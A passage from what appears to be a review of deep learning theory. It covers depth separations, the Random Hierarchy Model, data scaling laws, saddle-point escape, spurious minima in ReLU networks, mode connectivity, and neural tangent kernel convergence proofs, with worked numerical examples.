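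A network with one hidden layer adds its units together instead of composing them. Each rectified linear unit contributes one bend, so m units give at most m + 1 straight pieces. The sawtooth has 2^k pieces, so matching it exactly takes at least 2^k − 1 units. For k = 20, the shallow network needs at least 1,048,575 units, compared with 40 for the deep one.

Matus Telgarsky extended this argument in 2016 to compare networks of different depths and to cover approximate matches. Such results, called depth separations, prove that depth can save an exponential number of units, but not that practical tasks need depth. Ren, Dandi and colleagues note in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) that Telgarsky's theorem relies on extreme oscillations and concerns only what networks can represent. Such oscillations seem unlikely in a task like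 labelling photographs, where the correct label would have to flip back and forth a huge number of times as one pixel brightens.

### Counting the examples: the Random Hierarchy Model

None of the theorems about composition so far gives the number of examples a trained deep network needs. Cagnetta and colleagues devised an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, in which they could both predict and measure this number.

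The task works like a small grammar. Each class label has m alternative expansions, and each expansion is a string of s high-level symbols. Each of those symbols has m expansions into s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels, which produces a string of d = s^L symbols. The experimenters draw the expansion rules at random and keep them fixed. Strings that expand the same symbol are synonyms, and no string expands two different symbols. The network receives only the final string and the label, so it has to infer the rules and the intermediate symbols.

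With n_c classes, the number of examples that deep networks needed was close to

P* ≈ n_c·m^L

Since d = s^L, the factor m^L equals d^(ln m / ln s), so it grows as a power of d rather than exponentially. The table shows the formula's values for eight classes and eight symbols at every level, with m = 8 and s = 2.

| Levels, L | Length of input, d | Possible inputs | Examples needed, n_c·m^L |
|---|---|---|---|
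| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | About 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | About 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |

With these settings every possible string occurs, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the function isn't smooth. The class depends on all the symbols, so a few directions in the input don't determine it. The hierarchy makes the task learnable without low-dimensional data, smoothness or dependence on only a few directions.

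The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. A particular pair of symbols at a particular position occurs more often in some classes than in others, and synonyms have identical class frequencies, so a learner can identify synonyms by counting. With v symbols at each level, the frequencies of different pairs differ by a relative amount of about (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2). With P training examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) of them show a given pair in a given class, so the relative sampling error in each frequency is about (P/(n_c·m·v))^(−1/2). The difference equals the error when P = n_c·m^L. Once the network treats synonyms alike, it has in effect replaced each string of s symbols with one symbol, which makes the input s times shorter.

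The experiments support this account. The number of examples that convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed followed the formula as m, L and the number of classes varied, and deep fully connected networks behaved similarly. With that many examples, the networks' internal responses also stopped changing when one synonym replaced another. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs, as did deep networks set up so that training hardly changed their internal features, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

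The most telling test kept the hierarchy but chose rules that made every short string equally common in every class. Deep convolutional networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchy is therefore enough only if the low-level parts also correlate with the answer, which gives the network something to learn before it can recognize the whole input.

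The link to real images is looser because Cagnetta and colleagues did not measure the values they put into the formula. For CIFAR-10, they assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol because those values seemed reasonable. The formula then gave roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is in line with what modern networks need.

### From artificial grammars to real text

The original model makes all expansions equally likely, but in real text a few words are very common and most are rare. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, made the probability of the k-th most common expansion proportional to k^(−(1+a)). For classification, the error fell as P^(−a/(1+a)) once the number of training examples P was large, so with a = 1 a network needs four times the data to halve its error. The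 hierarchy determined how much data the network needed before this decline began. For predicting the next symbol, the hierarchy instead set the overall rate of improvement, and the unequal frequencies affected only the details of the curve.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, dropped the artificial grammar and applied the signal-and-noise argument to real text. Their theory needs two measurements:

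- The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit roughly as n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of size about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining error is the uncertainty that a longer context would have removed, and the loss approaches its limit as

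P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should extend the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and cut the excess loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, so ten times the data should cut the excess loss by about 28%. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection improved at rates consistent with these predictions, even though the team had not fitted the exponents to the learning curves.

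Of these theories, this one comes closest to predicting how much real data a real network needs. But the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because direct counting is infeasible for long contexts. Different architectures did give consistent values. The largest training sets it used also made only a few tens of tokens of context usable, while current language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

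### Existing is not the same as being found

Most of these results don't show that gradient descent can find good weights. The theorems of Barron and of Poggio and his collaborators prove only that such weights exist. The statistical rates concern how much information the examples contain, and a method that attains them might have to search through every possible network.

Gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every compositionally sparse function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 that no efficient method can learn all small circuits from examples if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography depends). All of these circuits are compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity guarantees that a compact network exists, but not that it can be learned. They argue that a sparse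 function is learnable when training data are available for each of its pieces, and suggest that text is easier than the worst case because it often spells out intermediate steps.

Ren and colleagues partly close the gap for the Random Hierarchy Model. They prove that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent can learn it from about m^L examples, given only inputs and labels, as long as strings with different meanings differ enough in their class frequencies. Their network groups the input in blocks of s symbols, so the correct tree is built in. It learns one layer at a time from the bottom up. Each layer passes its input through fixed random nonlinear functions and then fits a single weight matrix to predict the label, which is a convex problem. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks, also trained one layer at a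 time. According to Ren and colleagues, though, its training procedure receives the correct intermediate results. Ordinary end-to-end training does not supply these results, and it changes every layer at once on a loss surface that is not convex.

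## Why does gradient descent not get stuck?

One possible reason gradient descent rarely gets stuck in a poor local minimum is that the loss landscapes of practical networks have few such minima, or none that training is likely to reach. Theorists have proved a strong version of this claim for linear networks and disproved it for small networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). They do not yet know how wide a network must be, or how its weights must be initialized, to avoid poor minima.

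### The worst case

In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 or −1, depending on whether its weighted sum exceeds a threshold. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, they proved that the problem of deciding whether any weights fit every example in a labelled list is NP-complete. It is therefore one of thousands of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every case.

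The proof starts from set splitting, another problem of this kind. The task is to divide a set of items into two groups so that no subset in a given collection lies wholly inside one group. Blum and Rivest turned each item into a negative example and each subset into a positive one, so that each hidden unit corresponds to one of the groups. A method that could always train the network quickly would therefore solve every set-splitting problem quickly.

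The theorem concerns the hardest data for one fixed, tiny network. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network might be easy to train on the same data. For a variant of their network that is also NP-complete to train, they showed that a single threshold unit can fit the same examples if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Linear programming then finds the weights in polynomial time. If the original network has 100 inputs, the single unit has 5,050.

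Threshold units have zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train them. Smooth units can also be difficult to train. In 1995, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed that the squared loss of a single unit with an S-shaped nonlinear function can have exponentially many local minima. In their construction, each training example has only one nonzero input. The loss then splits into a sum of separate losses, one for each weight, and if each of these has two valleys, every combination of valleys is a local minimum. With 100 inputs, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, local minima.

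### Why most flat points should be saddles

A critical point is a point where the loss has zero slope in every direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the critical point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A local minimum is spurious if the loss is lower somewhere else.

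*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre et al., 2014) argued that saddle points are the main obstacle in high dimensions, because a minimum needs every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive. If the signs were independent coin flips, a critical point in a space of 100 weights would be a minimum with probability 2^−100. The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, but calculations from statistical physics give a similar result: on a random surface, critical points with high loss nearly always have some negative eigenvalues, so local minima are concentrated at low loss. The paper added that saddle points are surrounded by high-loss plateaus that slow training and look like local minima.

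This argument assumes that a network's loss behaves like a random function. Real losses have a lot of structure, including symmetries that give whole lines of weight settings the same loss. Counting critical points also doesn't show where training ends up. Minima attract nearby training paths while saddles repel almost all of them, so most runs could still end at minima even if minima are rare.

### Escaping a saddle

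The two-weight network from the first section, with loss L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², has a saddle at the origin. Its second derivatives are b² for a, a² for b, and 2ab − 1 for the mixed term. At (0, 0) the Hessian is therefore

[0, −1; −1, 0]

with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss rises along the line a = −b, where it equals ½(a² + 1)², and falls along the line a = b, where it equals ½(a² − 1)² until a reaches 1.

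Near the saddle point at the origin, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the sum of the weights, a + b, by about 1 + η and their difference, a − b, by about 1 − η, so the sum grows exponentially while the difference shrinks toward zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at a = b = 0.001, the weights pass 0.5 after about 67 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds only about 72 steps. Among nearby starting points, only those exactly on the line a = −b lead to the origin, and a random start has zero probability of landing on that line.

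A strict saddle is one whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues, and Panageas and Piliouras, proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, gradient descent from a random start converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. The proof generalises the two-weight case. Near a strict saddle, the points that flow into it form a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, so this surface has zero volume. Tracing the surface back through all earlier steps gives the set of starts that eventually land on it. This set also has zero volume, as long as a step of gradient descent never maps a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

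The original proofs ruled out squashing by assuming a smooth loss (one with a bounded β) and a step size below 1/β. Neural networks almost never satisfy this smoothness condition, according to *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025). Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved that, for almost every step size, squashing doesn't happen in networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and the usual nonlinear functions.

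The word "almost" is necessary. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar give a one-weight loss that equals θ² when |θ| > 2 and has a local maximum at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.5, every start with |θ| > 2 jumps to θ − 0.5 × 2θ = 0 and stays at the maximum. With a step size of 0.25, it jumps to θ/2. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends the avoidance theorem, with the same kind of exception, to a method that tries out step sizes as it goes.

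These theorems don't limit how long gradient descent takes to escape. In 2017, Du and colleagues constructed a loss on which gradient descent takes exponential time in the number of dimensions to pass a series of strict saddles. While one weight escapes from its saddle, the others shrink towards theirs, so each escape starts closer to the saddle and takes several times as long as the last. Adding small random pushes reduces the time to a polynomial in the number of dimensions, and the noise in SGD may help in a similar way.

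Gradient descent escapes more slowly from saddles without negative curvature. For example, with three weights and loss ½(abc − 1)², all the second derivatives are zero at the origin, and the loss along a = b = c = t is approximately ½ − t³ for small t. Starting from t = 0.001, with the same learning rate as before, escape takes about 10,000 steps instead of 67. The classical theorems don't cover such non-strict saddles, although *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) studies a class of them.

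### Linear networks have no bad minima

Avoiding saddles is enough only if the minima are good. They are for linear networks, and the proof for two layers is short.

Let the network compute ABx, where B is the first weight matrix and A the second, with at least as many hidden units as inputs. Let the loss be a convex function of the product AB, as the squared error is. Write G for the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of AB. Convexity means that G = 0 only at a global minimum, so we need to show that G = 0 at every local minimum. By the chain rule, the slopes with respect to A and B are zero when

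GBᵀ = 0 and AᵀG = 0

If the columns of B are linearly independent, the first equation forces G = 0. Otherwise, B has lower rank than the number of hidden units, so some combination u of the hidden units is zero for every input, meaning uᵀB = 0. Adding zuᵀ to A, for any small vector z, then leaves the product AB unchanged. The loss also stays the same, so if the original point was a local minimum, the new point is one too. Its slopes must also be zero, which gives (A + zuᵀ)ᵀG = 0. Subtracting AᵀG = 0 leaves u(zᵀG) = 0. Since u isn't zero and z can point in any direction, G must be 0.

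The same trick works in the two-weight network. At the origin b is 0, so moving a to 0.01 doesn't change the loss. But the slope of the loss with respect to b is then −0.01, so gradient descent can move again.

Baldi and Hornik proved the two-layer result for squared loss in 1989, and Kawaguchi extended it to any depth in 2016. Kamber and Parhi explain in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) that networks with two weight matrices have only strict saddles, while deeper ones also have non-strict saddles like the one in the three-weight example. So depth can slow a linear network's training without trapping it. However, a linear network of any depth could not tell a Samoyed from a wolf.

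### Bad minima in ReLU networks

Networks with nonlinear units behave differently. Most of the precise results are for teacher and student networks with one hidden layer, and random inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so a lack of data has no effect.

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a student network with two hidden units learning from a teacher with two hidden units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle of at most 90 degrees. They proved that every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle, unless one of the student's units has only zero weights. When training starts from small weights, both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher's two units, where the signal is strongest. This brings them close to a saddle, but they then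 separate, and from a typical start each comes to match a different teacher unit.

Gradient descent can get stuck in larger networks. In 2018, Safran and Shamir proved that spurious minima exist for teachers with six or more perpendicular units and students of the same size. They ran gradient descent until it stalled, then used a computer to verify that the slopes there were tiny, the curvatures were clearly positive, and the third derivatives were too small for the curvatures to stop being positive nearby. A local minimum therefore had to lie close to the stalling point.

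*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these minima. In each, some student units point away from the teacher's units, and the remaining units adjust to offset the resulting error. This adjustment makes all the slopes zero and keeps the misdirected units from turning around. The minima fall into families according to the number of misdirected units, and each family has its own loss. The table shows where runs from 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 units. The columns add up to less than 100% because some runs ended elsewhere.

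| Misdirected units | Student with 17 units | Student with 18 units | Student with 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Most runs got stuck in bad minima when the student network was exactly as large as the teacher, but almost none did when the student had two extra units. The second result is less certain than it looks, because in a separate comparison of training methods in the same work, plain gradient descent with two extra units succeeded in 77.5% of runs. The success rate was 99.5% when the output weights were trained too.

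### What extra units do to a minimum

One way to see why width helps is to take a stuck network and split one of its hidden units. Suppose the unit has input weights w and output weight v. Replace it with two copies that have the same input weights, and divide the output weight between them as λv and (1 − λ)v. The network computes the same function as before, and all the slopes are still zero. But the copies can now move apart. If we move the first copy's input weights by (1 − λ)δ and the second's by −λδ, the first-order effects cancel, and with a smooth nonlinear function σ the loss changes by approximately

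½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀMδ

Here M is the sum of r·v·σ″(w·x)·xxᵀ over the training examples x, where r is the prediction error on x. If M has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some δ lowers the loss for any λ other than 0 and 1, so the old minimum becomes a set of saddles. If all its eigenvalues are positive, a split with λ between 0 and 1 can still be a minimum, while a split with λ outside that range is a saddle.

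*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) uses a matrix of this kind, called the inner Hessian, to classify all such points for any number of copies. Apart from degenerate cases, splitting a unit at a local minimum always creates some saddles, and sometimes creates only saddles. Splitting a unit at a saddle creates only saddles. So widening a network in this way tends to create directions in which the loss decreases, though it doesn't guarantee one at any particular point where training is stuck.

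Widening a network doesn't remove every spurious minimum. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher network with two inputs and three units, pointing at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Its student networks have a spurious minimum at every width from three units upwards. With only two inputs, a unit's direction is a single angle, so the curvature that determines the effect of splitting the unit is a single number and can't have mixed signs. Here it is positive for one of the student's units, so splitting that unit into any number of copies doesn't create a downhill path out of the minimum.

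Changing the architecture can remove these bad minima, although adding width does not. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the minima disappear if both networks also have a direct linear connection from input to output and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. The proof requires the teacher's units to lie in one plane and covers only minima at which the student's output weights are not negative. It also doesn't show how often gradient descent would have reached the bad minima without the linear connection.

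Real training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss landscape harder to optimize over. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) divides the weight space of a two-layer ReLU network into regions according to which units are active on which training examples. Earlier work had found that, without weight decay, few regions contain spurious minima once the number of hidden units exceeds roughly n/d, for n examples with d inputs each. With weight decay, the requirement rises to about the smaller of n^d and 2^n. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs each, that is 10^30 units instead of 100. More units are needed because many weight settings fit the data, but only a few do so with the smallest possible weights. The paper also proves that the higher requirement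 is unavoidable for some data sets.

Even that width doesn't guarantee that training reaches the global minimum if the initial weights are small. For one family of data sets, they proved that a network with small initial weights and very weak weight decay almost certainly misses the global minimum, however wide it is. Their landscape result is informative when the initial weights are large, but such networks begin training in the kernel regime, where their internal features hardly change at first. Small initial weights let the features change early, which is closer to the feature learning that needs explaining.

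Missing the global minimum did little harm in this example. The network still fitted the training data almost perfectly, and it behaved like a single unit, which is a simpler solution than the global minimum. It was stuck only in the sense that its weights were larger than necessary. In other work, Boursier and Flammarion found that without weight decay, and starting from small weights, even infinitely wide ReLU networks can stop learning before they fit the data, which is a more serious failure.

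### Hard problems without bad minima

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, prove that a network with no bad minima can still be hard to train. They study tree tensor networks, which resemble linear networks but have branches. Each node combines several inputs by a rule that is linear in each input separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. Such a network can compute any logical formula in which each variable appears once, including parity, which is true when a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Gradient descent cannot learn parity functions in a polynomial number of steps.

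Nevertheless, Furman and colleagues prove that if some setting of the weights computes the target exactly, every local minimum is global, provided its weights are the smallest that compute the same function. If training with infinitesimal steps starts with weights that are minimal in this sense, they stay minimal throughout. Otherwise, some local minima can have a higher loss than the global minimum, but from any imperfect point some path still leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill.

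They suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddles. They prove that any critical point other than a global minimum uses only part of the network's capacity, much as B had to have less than full rank in the linear proof. For parity on n bits, they examine a "halfway learned" point at which every weight is ½. Within a small distance s of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times

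s^(n/2 + 1)

With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so at a distance of 0.1 the loss has fallen by no more than about 10^−17 times that constant, and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Since easy and hard targets alike can have a good landscape in this sense, the landscape cannot explain why networks learn practical tasks quickly. The speed of learning must also depend on the target, for instance on whether its parts each give a signal of their own, as in the Random Hierarchy Model.

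### Solutions that join up

Experiments on larger networks have found another helpful feature of the landscape, called mode connectivity. In 2018, two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler, looked for low-loss paths between pairs of networks trained from different random starts. They found curves along which the training loss stayed nearly constant, and in Garipov's work the test loss did too. This suggests that the separate solutions are parts of one connected region of low loss.

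The two-weight network shows how extra units can produce this. Its solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on separate curves, and any path between them has to pass through a point where a = 0 and the loss is ½. With a second hidden unit, the network computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. We can now lower both of the first unit's weights from 1 to 0 while raising a₂b₂ from 0 to 1, then lower them to −1 while bringing a₂b₂ back to 0. If we keep the sum of the two products at 1 throughout, the loss stays at zero.

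Theorems confirm this for very wide networks. If a two-layer ReLU network has more hidden units than there are training examples, its global minima form one connected set, and from every point some path leads to a global minimum without going uphill. For ImageNet that would take over 1.2 million hidden units. A path may also start out flat, and gradient descent does not move along flat directions. The experiments connect solutions that training had already found, so they can't show how many bad minima lie elsewhere.

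Some apparent minima are channels in which the loss keeps falling very slowly. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on regression tasks and often found that the loss had almost stopped falling while the weights kept growing. In these channels, two units develop nearly identical input weights while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. Their weighted difference approaches the derivative of a unit, a function that the network couldn't otherwise express with so few units. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima.

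### Training curves that look convex

A different kind of evidence comes from language models. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared the loss curves of transformers with up to 210 million weights with a formula that applies to SGD on convex functions. The formula is an upper bound on how far the loss can be from its minimum after T steps. For a constant learning rate, chosen as well as possible, the bound is about

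DG·√((1 + ln T)/T)

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and G limits the size of the gradients. If the learning rate instead stays constant for most of training and then falls steadily to zero, the ln T term disappears. The improvement comes as a sudden drop in the bound during the final phase.

Real training runs show the same drop at the same stage. The formula also correctly predicts that the best peak learning rate for a cosine-shaped schedule is about twice the best one for a constant-then-falling schedule. Schaipp and colleagues then used the theory to choose learning rates for longer runs of models with 124 million and 210 million weights, and the models reached noticeably lower losses than they did with the old learning rate.

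The formula matches only the shape of the curves, since the team set D and G to 1 instead of measuring them. The formula is also for SGD, while the team trained the models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The match doesn't imply that the loss surface is convex. The two-weight surface isn't convex either, but near (1, 1) gradient descent behaves much as it would in a convex bowl. These training runs plausibly spend most of their time in regions that behave like convex ones, where their speed depends mainly on step sizes and noise. Nobody has yet proved why a large transformer should reach such a region and stay there.

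## What has been proved about very wide networks?

Several groups proved in 2018 and 2019 that gradient descent brings a network's training loss to zero if the network is wide enough and starts from suitable random weights, even though the loss surface is non-convex. The proofs work because the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so the network behaves like a linear model. The theorems' main weakness is that such a network learns no new features.

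### Training as a linear equation

Write w₀ for the initial weights. As long as the weights w stay close to w₀, the network's output on an input x is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the list of slopes of the output, not the loss, with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of x. Its features are the slopes at w₀, which depend on the random initial weights and not on training.

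Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced a function that compares two inputs using these slopes:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w)

This neural tangent kernel (NTK) is large and positive when changing the weights to raise the output on x also raises it on x′.

Now take n training examples and the loss ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and write rᵢ for the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. With infinitesimal steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the velocity −Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ). By the chain rule, the error on example i changes at the rate −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)rⱼ. If r is the list of all n errors and K the n × n matrix of kernel values, then

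dr/dt = −Kr

This equation holds for any network, but K usually changes as the weights do. If K stays constant, the part of r that lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). The part with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, shrinks most slowly. If λ_min is positive, every error goes to zero, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2λ_min·t).

### Two examples worked by hand

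Consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x)

where each aₖ is fixed at +1 or −1 and only the wₖ change. The slope with respect to wₖ is aₖx/√m if unit k is active on x, and zero otherwise. So K(x, x′) is x·x′ times the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. For infinitely many units with random weights, that share is (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives this formula.

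Take two inputs of length 1 that are 60° apart. Half of the units are active on each input and a third are active on both, and x·x′ = ½, so

K = [1/2, 1/6; 1/6, 1/2]

The eigenvalues are 2/3, for errors that are equal on both examples, and 1/3, for errors that are equal and opposite. Suppose the network starts with output 0 on both inputs and the targets are 3 and 1. The errors are then

r(t) = −2e^(−2t/3)(1, 1) − e^(−t/3)(1, −1)

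They start at −3 and −1, giving a loss of 5. By t = 3 they are −0.64 and 0.10, and the loss is 0.21. By t = 6 the loss is 0.02.

If the inputs are 6° apart, the eigenvalues become 0.98 and 0.019. The network learns the average of the two targets quickly, but it learns their difference about 17 times more slowly than at 60°. For identical inputs, the smaller eigenvalue is zero because no network can produce two different outputs for the same input.

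The smallest eigenvalue can make training look slower than it is. If both targets were 2, the errors would lie entirely along the fast direction and the eigenvalue of 1/3 would have no effect. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) looks for a tighter bound because the standard one doesn't match measured training curves.

### Why width keeps the kernel constant

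Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, K doesn't depend on the particular random weights drawn and stays constant over any fixed length of training. In the example above, each hidden unit's effect on the output carries a factor of 1/√m. If every unit moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, each changes the output by about 1/m, and all m units together change it by about 1. With a million units, each has to move only about 0.001, so very few units switch between active and inactive on any training example.

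Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem about finite networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. As long as the weights stay near their starting values, K hardly changes and λ_min stays well above zero. The error then shrinks exponentially, which limits how far the weights can move. With enough units, the weights stay so close to their starting values that K never changes much. The squared error therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. They also proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

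Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to SGD and to deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones. Their proof requires only that no two training inputs are identical and that the width is polynomial in the number of examples n, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. They acknowledge that the polynomials are large. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, calculated that this proof needs a width of about n²⁴ and reduced the requirement to n⁸. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, reduced it to n³ and showed that only the last hidden layer has to be that wide. The table omits all factors other than the power of n.

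| Proof | Network | Width required | Width for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep | n²⁴ | 10⁷² |
| Zou and Gu | Deep | n⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Nguyen | Deep, one wide layer | n³ | 10⁹ |
| Nguyen | One hidden layer | n² | 10⁶ |

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest existing requirements for standard weight scalings. The width must grow as n² for deep networks, while for networks with one hidden layer, the width multiplied by the number of inputs must grow as n^(5/3).

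These requirements are still far from practice. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes a comparatively mild one, due to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, which is that the number of weights must exceed the square of the number of examples. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, that means 1.44 trillion weights, or 24,000 times as many as SuperVision had. The theorems give widths that are sufficient but not necessary. Much of the excess may arise because the theorems have to cover any labels, including random ones.

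### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The proofs share a more general idea, which dates from 1963. A loss L with minimum value zero satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in some region if, for a constant μ > 0,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μL(w)

throughout the region. In words, the surface must be steep wherever the loss is high. A flat point in the region must therefore have zero loss, which rules out both saddles and spurious minima. With infinitesimal steps the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). With finite steps and a loss surface whose smoothness constant is β, any learning rate η up to 1/β multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ per step. None of this requires convexity.

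For squared error, the constant in the PL condition comes from λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix K. The gradient of the loss L is Σᵢ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where rᵢ is the error on example i. Its squared length is rᵀKr, which is at least 2λ_min·L. The PL condition therefore holds wherever λ_min stays above some positive number.

The two-weight network from the first section shows how this works on a non-convex surface. Its loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², and with a single example at x = 1 its kernel is the number a² + b². The squared gradient is 2(a² + b²)L, so the PL condition holds everywhere outside any small circle around the origin. The saddle is at the origin, where the kernel is zero. The region outside the circle includes (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the loss is zero, and the surface there is not convex.

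Nguyen's proof is short because it uses only part of the kernel. K is a sum of matrices, one per layer, and none has negative eigenvalues, so λ_min is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the last layer's matrix. That matrix depends only on the outputs of the last hidden layer, so Nguyen does not need to track which units switch on or off elsewhere. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) had already used the PL condition to show that a single layer of width n is enough, but its argument does not cover ReLUs.

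*From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) proves that finite networks satisfy the PL condition inside a region of explicit radius, so training converges exponentially as long as it stays in that region. A practical network need not satisfy the condition everywhere.

### Fitting without learning features

A network with a constant kernel is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training. It fits its data by adjusting a linear model on random features set at initialization. The kernel's measure of similarity between two photographs is fixed before training begins, so the network can't learn that the shape of a muzzle matters more than the colour of the snow. Computing K and solving a linear system would give the same predictor without training a network.

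The theory explains how a network can fit its training set, but not why trained networks predict so well. In 2019, Arora, Du and colleagues computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. The kernel reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 6 percentage points below finite networks of the same design trained without batch normalisation and similar aids. The gap was far larger on the Random Hierarchy Model, where lazily trained networks failed to use the hierarchy. Theorists have also proved that feature learning beats every kernel on some tasks.

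The kernel regime is still useful. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) reports that kernel theory can accurately predict the test error of linearised networks, and cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear. A pre-trained model already has good features, so small changes may be enough.

### The scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in 2019 that training can be lazy at any width. If a network's output is multiplied by a large constant α and the initial weights give an output near zero, tiny changes in the weights are enough to reach the targets, so the features barely change.

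This is easy to calculate for the two-weight network f(x) = α·a·b·x, starting at a = 1 and b = 0 and trained with infinitesimal steps on the target y = x. Training keeps a² − b² constant, so we can work out the final values of a and b.

- With α = 1, the weights end at a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, and a² + b² rises from 1 to 2.24.
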